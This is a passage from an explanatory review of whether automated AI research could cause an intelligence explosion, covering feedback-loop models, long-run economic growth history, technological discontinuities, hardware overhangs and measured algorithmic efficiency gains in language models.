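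Suppose, with invented figures, that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly speeds up discovery by 0.2 percent. It also makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and each 1 percent of capability speeds up discovery by 1.8 percent. Multiplying 0.5 by 1.8 gives the loop a strength of 0.9. Adding the direct effect brings the total to 1.1, and progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips for experiments halved the last link to 0.9, the loop's strength would fall to 0.45 and the total to 0.65. Weakening one link can therefore stop the acceleration even if the other is unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the links are unlikely to stay constant, since shortages of human judgement, compute or data could weaken them as research speeds up.

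AI could also get better at AI research without getting better at much else. In another version of the model, only a narrow kind of ability helps to find algorithms, while a broad kind produces economic value. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while most of the economy changed slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, and expect it mostly in tasks whose results are easy to check. A narrow acceleration would not by itself produce superintelligence, but it could lead to it if the narrow system discovered, say, an algorithm that learns from very few examples in any field.

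Progress can accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. If AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, the total is still 50.5. Overall efficiency can't more than double until somebody improves the other process. Progress may also stall because a method is close to its own limit. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's possible speed can at most double its speed. Outsiders who see research speeding up during a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

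The models also usually assume that better algorithms are equally useful on any amount of hardware. An appendix to the paper gives an extreme alternative, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A measures the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000, and better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute, so a software-only explosion would stop immediately. But if T is 10,000 and A is 100, better algorithms can raise capability a hundredfold before hardware becomes the limit. This second case is a hardware overhang. The explosion and overhang accounts therefore depend on each other, because if large gains from software need large computers, a laboratory can have a software-only explosion only when it already has those computers.

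### When revenue buys more chips

A feedback loop that is too weak to accelerate growth through software alone may do so once it includes money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data, and these produce more capable AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, develops a general theory of such connected loops. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, each loop has a different set of inputs that build up over time, such as algorithms, training chips and data. A table of numbers, called a matrix, records how strongly each input speeds up the growth of each of the others. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a single number that combines all these effects, is above 1.

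For AI, the condition reduces to a sum of three parts: the core software loop, the effect of spending revenue on training compute and data, and the effect of spending it on chips for research. If the software loop on its own contributed 0.6, for instance, progress would fade. Adding 0.36 from training compute and data and 0.24 from research chips would bring the total to 1.2, and progress would accelerate.

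The same condition applies to a whole economy or to one company's budget. A company can buy more chips as soon as its sales grow, as AI companies already do, but buying enough to affect the whole economy would take much longer. So the economic loops make acceleration more likely but also slower and more dependent on outside firms, as Forethought argues for explosions that need new factories. A company that gets most of the new revenue could still pull ahead of its competitors.

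### Laboratories that learn from each other

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts gains inside a laboratory, gains passed between laboratories and limits on hardware into one framework. He starts with a reproduction number, like the number of new infections that each case of a disease causes. For AI it is

R = χ × a ÷ σ

where a is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of this benefit that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. If a is 3, χ is one half and σ is 2, then R is 0.75, and each gain leads to a smaller one. If the laboratory got all of the benefit into its next system, R would be 1.5, and the gains would grow.

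As in the growth equation, more money or staff can speed up progress without changing R. The length of the development cycle separately limits how fast gains can grow. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow by at most 50% every six months, however much research the laboratory does in that time. Ord makes a similar point about generation times, although Burtsev derives his from a different equation.

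He extends the idea to several laboratories with a matrix. Suppose there are two, and an improvement worth one unit leads to a further 0.7 units in the laboratory that made it and 0.4 units in the other:

| | From laboratory A | From laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| To laboratory A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To laboratory B | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but together they can. If A makes an improvement worth one unit, the next round brings 0.7 units in A and 0.4 in B, or 1.1 in total. The round after that brings 0.65 in A and 0.56 in B, or 1.21 in total. The total keeps growing by 10 percent a round because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is 1.1.

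The gap between the laboratories also shrinks, from 1 unit to 0.3 and then to 0.09. In a symmetrical pair like this one, each round multiplies the total by the sum of the two numbers and the gap by their difference.

| Gain within each laboratory | Gain passed to the other | Total multiplies by | Gap multiplies by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | Both accelerate and the lead disappears |
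| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Gains fade in both |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Both accelerate and the lead grows |

The first row is a small version of the distributed account, and the last resembles the account in which one laboratory pulls ahead. Both have the same total growth, so the overall speed of AI progress would not distinguish them. One would have to measure how much laboratories learn from each other. The second row also shows that secrecy, which protects a leader's advantage, could prevent an explosion altogether if no laboratory can accelerate alone.

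Burtsev illustrates the framework with scenarios that he says are not forecasts. He sets a ceiling on what current methods can achieve, and places AGI halfway to it and superintelligence at 80 percent. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to match expert surveys. He then varies only the parameter *a*.

| Value of a | Highest value of R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
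|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback shortens the wait for superintelligence by about 22 years even in the second row, where R never comes near 1. In the third row, R is above 1 for a while but drops back below it well before AGI. These patterns are more useful than the dates, because no measurement supports the values of a, and the positions of AGI and superintelligence are arbitrary. The scenarios come from one preprint and show what the equations can produce, but they give no evidence about which row is closest to reality.

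Another set of scenarios compares types of competition. Closed laboratories take 6.1 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, rival blocs of countries take 4.4, and an open community of laboratories takes 2.8, despite putting in the least research effort. But Burtsev gave the open community strong transfer between its members from the start. The result shows that sharing could matter more than effort, but it doesn't show whether real laboratories share that much.

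### Spare hardware

Burtsev represents spare hardware capacity as the ratio of the computing power available when the software for AGI is ready to the amount AGI needs. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that the supply grows by about 28 percent a year. In the scenario with a = 3, hardware never causes a delay if the ratio is 8. If the ratio is 2, computing power runs short between AGI and superintelligence, and if it is 0.75, the shortage delays AGI itself.

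Eight times is enough there only because the transition takes almost twelve years, which gives people time to build more computing power. In the fastest scenario the transition takes less than six months, so nearly all the computing power would have to exist at the start, with spare capacity of about 90 times what AGI requires. With only eight times, people would wait about ten years for the hardware at Burtsev's rate of growth, or just under two years at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate. In this framework a very fast explosion requires a large overhang, unless new algorithms greatly reduce the hundredfold increase in computing power that superintelligence is assumed to need.

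### Beyond the range of the data

Economists have mostly tested equations like Jones's on growth of a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would involve growth hundreds of times faster, with a workforce thousands of times larger than any that has existed in the field. The models' results depend on λ and β, whose values come from periods when people did the research. Cunningham and colleagues also have almost no direct evidence for the link between AI capability and research output, so even their finding that the loop is currently too weak is tentative.

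More data on recent progress would not settle the matter either. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent in the third. The equation with r above 1 could fit those months, but so could a curve that never reaches infinity. Ord points out that the two differ in how growth behaves at levels nobody has reached yet. An estimate of r above 1 is some evidence that acceleration could continue, but only if the relationship between A and its growth keeps the same form.

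It is also unclear what A should measure. Most of the models use efficiency, which translates directly into a number of AI researchers. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the bound holds only if the extra labour is useful.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a system's success rate rises from 90 percent to 99 and then 99.9, the number of tasks it completes per mistake grows about tenfold each time. An infinite number of tasks per mistake would just mean a perfect score on that kind of task. Ord thinks METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can complete has a similar weakness. He suggests that governments consider requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Laboratories can work these out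 from dates, without first agreeing on how to measure intelligence.

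## What the history of growth and technology shows

World economic growth has accelerated before. But growth in the richest countries has been fairly steady for two centuries, so researchers studying an acceleration have to look much further back, to periods with no economic statistics.

### World output since the Stone Age

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output, beginning two million years ago. For most of that time, the estimates are guesses about population combined with the assumption that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Hanson's preferred model has three periods, each with its own constant doubling time.

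| Period | Doubling time of world output | Speed compared with the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

Hanson also counts an earlier period, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly than the hunters' economy did. If growth sped up by one of these three factors in the next period, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the paper's final version, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

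The transition to farming was sharper than the transition to industry. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming displaced hunting quickly. Industry took over more gradually because machines also made farms more productive. If the same reasoning applies to AI, systems that replace workers would bring a sharper transition than systems that help them.

The projection is much less precise than it looks. Hanson also tried a sum of four exponential curves, which fitted almost as well (an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7) with the same number of adjustable values. That version gives a next doubling time between 18 days and 4 years. In the preferred model, if the industrial period had lasted for only as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next period would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Neither date was right, but there are too few cases to establish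 the pattern or for these misses to refute it.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used one equation for the whole of history. In its simplest form, it is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output and s and B are constants. This is Sandberg's equation with φ equal to 1+B, so output reaches infinity at a definite date whenever B is above 0. From estimates going back to 10,000 BCE, Roodman put B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. He added random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries, which could in principle have prevented the infinity. They made almost no difference. The median date for the explosion is 2047, and the chance that it never comes is about 1 in 10^69.

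That tiny probability holds only if the equation is right, and recent growth gives reason to doubt it. Without the shocks, an explosion in 2047 would require the economy to have been growing by 6 or 7 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4 percent a year. Starting from that rate, the same equation gives a date of about 2069. An equation of this form has also failed before. It was used in 1960 to project that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth has since slowed to about 1 percent a year. Roodman thinks the result may point to a large increase in output, most plausibly because of AI, or to a collapse, but he doesn't expect output to become infinite.

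*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) explains how growth could accelerate for 10,000 years and then hold steady for the last 150. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that in models like Charles Jones's, even steady growth needs an exponentially growing population, so the absence of acceleration since 1880 is not surprising.

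AI could restore the feedback loop, because money can buy chips and chips can run AI researchers. This possibility is a better reason to take the ancient acceleration seriously than how well any curve fits the data, but it supports fast growth across an economy more than an explosion inside one laboratory. Figures for total world output don't show who owns the part that is growing.

### How good the early figures are

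*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) re-examines the sources of these estimates. Michael Kremer's much-cited 1993 paper had supported the idea that growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The best archaeological data were weakly at odds with the theory. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. On his reading, history gives little reason to expect another speed-up.

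In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman points out that Garfinkel mostly tested whether B is 1, although any B above 0 leads to a singularity. But he concedes that acceleration may come in episodes. When he fitted his equation to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than the equation predicted, with a p-value of about 0.1. He adds that episodes don't rule out a singularity. If the economy doubled every week or two in Hanson's next period, the period after that could begin within days and have a doubling time of seconds.

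Christiano also replied to Garfinkel in the comments on the post, agreeing that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably useless, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 would change the conclusion. But he argued that discarding them also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration. That model needs fewer adjustable numbers than three separate exponentials and, in his view, fits the better data since 1500 far more closely.

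Christiano is right that the simpler model, a single accelerating curve, deserves some credit for its simplicity, which Hanson's comparison neglects. The curve's average error on Hanson's data was 10 percent, much larger than his own model's, but it had far fewer adjustable parameters. Still, Garfinkel's criticism weakens both sides, because Hanson and Roodman both need the early estimates. We can still conclude that growth has sped up greatly at least once, and that the change took a century or more.

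Even steady exponential growth may be the wrong description of recent history. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages, and that these amounts stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods. If they are right, percentage growth in productivity slows between the steps, and nothing since about 1930 looks like the approach to a singularity. AI could still cause another step, but the earlier ones were far smaller than the change Hanson projects.

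### Jumps in particular technologies

World output could grow smoothly while individual technologies jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020, looked for such jumps. They gathered suggestions of inventions that might have caused sudden progress, chose ways to measure each one, and compared every new data point with the trend before it. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

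Of the 38 trends they studied, 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 15 had one of at least a century. They then judged whether the earlier trend had been clear enough to show that the jump was real. Twelve trends had a jump of at least a century that passed this check, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

Nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years of progress at once in the energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, brought 2,085 years of progress in how fast a short message could cross the ocean. But the researchers found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made explosives more cost-effective, and no jump of even ten years in how much information telecommunications could carry over a distance. Jumps were also much more common in some kinds of measure than in others.

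| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| One technical quantity, such as the brightness of a lamp | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The third row matters most for AI, because claims about superintelligence are about how well a system does its job. None of the six trends in that row jumped by a century's worth of progress, which supports the gradualist expectation of smooth progress, although six is a small sample. The investigation also covered two measures of AI. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition also had no jump of that size in 2012, when AlexNet, the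 neural network that set off the boom in deep learning, won a competition, but the earlier trend was only two years long.

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their figures are a rough upper limit on how often technology jumps in general. Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the assumed trend. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been hyperbolic. People could disagree in the same way about the start of an intelligence explosion, because accelerating growth looks like a jump to anyone who expects growth to stay at a constant percentage.

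Even a real jump in technology does not necessarily give one actor a lasting lead. In 1945, only the United States had the atomic bomb, which represented 7,000 years' worth of progress in explosives, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. But four years would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion.

### Leaps after a pause

A hardware overhang requires one ingredient of a technology to keep improving while the technology itself stands still. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* reports a search of several hundred graphs from the case studies on jumps and a database of costs and production. The search was for a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because the ingredients had improved in the meantime.

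The land speed record came closest to a hardware overhang. Progress stopped in 1939 when the war diverted industry, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose by 164 miles per hour a year for two years, compared with 1.8 before. It still didn't quite reach the pre-war trend, and then progress paused again. Few people were trying, and even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. With more money, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner and made progress smoother. Greenblatt expects the same of AI developers with large clusters.

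Readers discussing the search proposed another case, the naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in 1922, which largely stopped the building of battleships until it lapsed in 1936. By one count, the American fleet grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The search's author found a possible overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. Some of the tonnage figures were also wrong by a factor of ten. The simplest explanation for the American growth is that the country was at war and spent far more on ships.

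Several factors may explain why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may be slow to return. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its main ingredient, that ingredient will improve more slowly too. This last factor applies strongly to AI chips but hardly at all to jet engines, since racing cars were never a significant part of the jet engine market.

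This is fairly good evidence against a leap after a pause in AI development, but it is less relevant to a late discovery in software. The search excluded, by design, pauses caused by technical difficulties. One of these, in optical cables, matched the expected pattern better than any other case found. Progress stalled because the next generation of cable needed three changes at once, and when engineers managed all three, performance caught up with the old trend. An algorithm that needs several insights at once would be delayed in the same way. Nobody seems to have searched systematically for such cases.

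### Research that gets harder

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They found, in data on industries, products and individual firms, that research effort was rising while productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example, which Thorstad cited against Bostrom, is chip density. Keeping it doubling at the same pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than 6 percent as much to the growth rate as one did then.

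Gradualists can cite this as a reason why AI research won't lead to runaway growth, but the figure for chips leaves plenty of room for acceleration. Chip density doubled about every two years, while research effort rose eighteenfold over four decades, doubling about every ten years. In the growth equation of the previous section, when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. For chips that is about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If chips had been doing the research, and each gain in density had supplied proportionally more researchers, progress would have sped up enormously.

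The true value is probably lower, since some of the gain came from increasingly expensive factories rather than from researchers. Other fields could easily fall below the threshold. If a technology improves by 2 percent a year while research effort grows by 4 percent, r is only 0.5. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with both an explosion and growth that slows down. The outcome for AI depends on how the two growth rates compare in AI research itself.

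Roodman notes that a whole economy can also accelerate while research gets harder. If twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce twice as much, then doubling their technology as well more than doubles output. The surplus can pay for still more workers, machines and research, which can outweigh the falling return on research.

### Brains and culture

Human evolution is the only known case of general intelligence emerging, so both sides cite it as evidence. Our brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and consist of much the same parts. The two lines separated only six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Yet people have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees live much as they always have. If such a modest change made the difference, a small improvement that carries an AI past some threshold might take it from achieving little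 to achieving almost anything. Christiano replies that AI developers select for usefulness, which evolution did not do. This weakens the comparison but does not refute it.

Timing is the better argument against a leap. Hanson estimates that our ancestors took 224,000 years to double their numbers, even after they had hands and large brains. Growth became more than a hundred times faster with farming and again with industry, but human brains barely changed in between, so bigger or better brains can't explain either acceleration. The number of people and the knowledge they inherited had changed. Open Philanthropy's plain-language account of Roodman's work compares people with viruses. People can use language to spread a useful idea around the world, whereas a virus can't pass a useful mutation to other viruses around the world. On this view, growth comes from the network of people rather than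 from any one brain, which favours the distributed account.

But culture also needs a brain that can absorb it. Chimpanzees brought up by people don't learn to read or do algebra, so some change in the human brain, possibly a small one, must have let people accumulate knowledge on this scale. That change could have been a threshold whose effects took a very long time to appear, because people learn slowly and most of what they know is lost when they die. AI systems have already crossed much of this threshold, since developers train them on the writing of billions of people. The human case provides no evidence about whether there is a higher one.

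Human history somewhat resembles a hardware overhang. People had brains of the modern size for hundreds of thousands of years before they invented farming, writing and controlled experiments, which let them achieve far more with the same brains. The gain was huge but gradual, and even in the farming period output took nine centuries to double. People had to teach each new method to one another, generation after generation, whereas a company that found a better algorithm could install it on all its machines within days.

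## What measurements of algorithms and hardware show

The size of the leap a better algorithm could bring depends on how much more it lets the same hardware do. Researchers can measure this most cleanly on tasks that have stayed the same for decades, because they can work out how a new program would have performed on an old computer.

### Chess and other old problems

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace collected records of progress in areas such as chess, factoring large numbers and physics simulation. She found that the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as the gains from better hardware. Most of the improvements were small and formed fairly smooth curves over periods of years.

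Chess gives the clearest example of an overhang. In 1997, Deep Blue, a purpose-built IBM supercomputer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that the modern program Stockfish could have played at that level on a desktop PC from 1994. He estimated that better algorithms gave the same gain as about a hundred times more computing power. But programmers needed about two decades to develop that software, improving it a little at a time. A hundredfold gain over twenty years averages about 26 percent a year.

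Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines than conventional programs do. Some of the newer method's advantage therefore depends on newer hardware. Experiments on language models have since shown a similar pattern.

### Estimating the efficiency of language models

Researchers often judge a language model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They then ask how much computation a developer needs to reach a given loss.

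The simplest method is to choose one performance target and track the computing or training time needed to reach it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the computing needed to match AlexNet at image recognition. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. These gains come to about 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold a year.

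A fixed target soon becomes too easy to reveal much about the best models. Researchers can instead compare many models of different sizes and dates, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra computing, and credit the rest to algorithms. Suppose a new model used 20 times as much computing as an older one, but the old methods would have needed 60 times as much to match it. Algorithms then get credit for the remaining factor of three. Economists measure total factor productivity in much the same way. The weakness of this method is that any mistake about computing, data or the test itself counts as algorithmic progress.

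Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the method to hundreds of language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. That is 2.8-fold progress a year, with a range of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. They estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models evaluated on different tests on one scale of ability, gives higher estimates, though they are broadly consistent with earlier work.

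Other estimates cover every stage of development, including training done after a model's main training. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold. The second comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In December 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team suggested that the rate for developers catching up with earlier models might be as high as 60-fold.

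| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Matching GPT-2's loss, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Main training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold or 10-fold |
| Catching up with a level already reached | Up to 60-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Those based on loss in the main training don't reflect later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, although these models cost much more to run. One change of that size can push an estimate for a short period far above the long-run average.

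Catching up is also easier than leading. A follower can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, copy methods that others have tested, and concentrate on the abilities that the benchmarks measure. In an intelligence explosion, the catch-up rate would determine how quickly a laboratory could make its existing AI researchers cheaper, and the rate at the frontier would determine how quickly it could make better ones.

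The highest estimates also rely on the poorest data, because developers have published little about their training compute since 2024. Even the older figures may be too high, because the laboratories with the most compute also tend to use the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis suggesting that correcting for this could shrink the 22,000-fold gain by about a factor of ten, which would leave progress at roughly twofold a year.

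### Taking the improvements out again

Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues, an MIT-led team, tested the improvements directly by training small Transformers, swapping modern components for older ones, and measuring how much more computing the older versions needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, improved efficiency 7.9-fold at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

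The team then included rough figures from other research for changes it hadn't tested: twofold for splitting a model into specialised parts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing up text. This brought the total to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times less than the estimate of 22,000-fold.

Their proposed explanation is that some improvements help more on bigger computers. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that the gap between them widened. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM for an easy target and 29 times as efficient for a harder one. If the trend continued, the Transformer's advantage would have been about 77-fold with the computing that developers used in 2017, and the advantage of an early version of the Transformer would have reached 352-fold by 2023.

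Another gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers divide computing between model size and training data. Influential advice from 2020 was to use most of any increase in computing for larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the amount of training data should grow just as fast as the model. The change matters little for small models, but it produced a gain of about 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023.

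| Improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements included in the total | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,400-fold |

The first two rows account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. With little computing, the whole gain since 2012 may have been only 20-fold. Moore's law alone would have made hardware 32 times better in a decade.

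The exact multipliers are doubtful. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the 2023 figures extend the trend to far more computing. A small error in the LSTM's rate of improvement would change those figures a great deal. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. The team tested no improvements in data and nothing invented after 2023. But the widening gap doesn't depend on the extrapolation, because the team observed it within the range they tested.

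The choice of baseline also affects measured progress, which can look exponential even at a laboratory that has invented nothing. If a laboratory kept the same modern algorithm for years and trained larger models, its efficiency would appear to rise by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. The apparent gain over the LSTM arises because the modern design's advantage grows with scale.

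### A leap with current methods, or with a new one

The measured rate of about threefold a year comes from a period when the computing power used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If much of the gain came from that growth, progress would have been slower on fixed hardware.

This weakens the overhang account for current methods. Developers already use the Transformer, and their largest runs benefit from its advantage at scale. To get much more out of the same chips, they would have to rely on smaller refinements, and more than a decade of those produced less than a tenfold gain at small scale. A large developer would need another source of improvement to achieve a thousandfold gain.

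If the extrapolation is right, a laboratory with 2023's computers but only 2012's algorithms could have improved its efficiency more than 3,000-fold by switching to 2023's algorithms. That would have been a very large hardware overhang. Most of the gain would have come from one change of design, so the record doesn't rule out another large gain from a method nobody has found yet.

The Transformer is a possible precedent for such a discovery. Estimates of its advantage in 2017 range from about 20-fold to 77-fold, or around three to four years of progress at threefold a year. That is less than the ten years of progress AI Impacts required to count a jump in its study of past technologies. The advantage also grew over several years as developers built larger computers. Google had published the design, so no single company kept the advantage to itself. But much larger computers already exist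 today, and whoever makes a similar discovery might not publish it.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could look ordinary or even harmful in small tests and prove valuable only at large scale. This makes a late discovery more plausible, because researchers could overlook a good idea for years. But a company with a lot of hardware would then probably make the discovery, rather than one of the small groups experimenting with brain-like algorithms that Byrnes worries about.

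Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that past progress may understate what developers could achieve on fixed hardware. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers every year. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. No large developer has yet had to work with a fixed supply of chips.

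### The returns to research effort

Growing compute also complicates the estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues based their example of a tenfold acceleration in 17 months on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of software efficiency in three fields of AI with the number of published papers, which they used as a measure of research effort.

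The central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models was entirely above 1, but those for computer vision and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) extended below it. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that fully automated research would probably accelerate.

But counting papers about language is a poor way to measure effort, because it leaves out some of the work that improved language models. For example, residual connections, which are shortcuts between a network's layers, came largely from research on computer vision. If the missing work grew more slowly than the work Ho and Whitfill counted, the true r would be higher. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

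Compute biases the estimate in the other direction, because counting papers attributes to researchers discoveries that extra chips made possible. Davidson adds that each new scale of hardware may have offered its own easy discoveries, since nobody had designed algorithms for computers that large before. A software-only explosion would have neither source of progress. The forum post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* estimates that algorithms improved three- to fourfold a year while research labour grew 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. If more hardware caused nearly all of that improvement, adding researchers without adding hardware would achieve little.

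Ho and Whitfill's other approach includes compute. They estimate that from late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold and the efficiency of language models threefold. They weight compute and labour by their shares of research spending, because a company in a competitive market should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to research. They estimate that compute's share is about two-thirds, which gives an r of 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 by a similar method, with efficiency and research effort both tripling every year.

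Those values apply when research compute and labour grow together. If only AI labour grows, r must be multiplied by labour's share, which is one-third here. The table shows the results for other shares.

| Share of compute in research | r if compute and labour both grow | r if only labour grows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| One-quarter | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| One-half | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Two-thirds | 0.96 | 0.32 |

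With these growth rates, progress accelerates on fixed hardware only if compute's share is below about 16 percent. The same correction lowers the estimates based on papers from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their estimates would fall below 1.

This seriously weakens the 17-month example but doesn't refute it. The figures for OpenAI leave out university research, much as the paper counts leave out other fields. The calculation also assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute, though less and less efficiently. If labour is a better substitute than that, r could still be above 1, but if it is a worse one, extra AI researchers could soon add almost nothing.

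### Whether researchers can stand in for chips

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is 2, a company will use four times as much compute per researcher. If it is 1, the company will use twice as much, and if it is 0, it won't change the mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute. Economists call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

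The next table applies the standard formula, with equal weight on labour and compute, to a laboratory whose research labour grows while its chips stay fixed.

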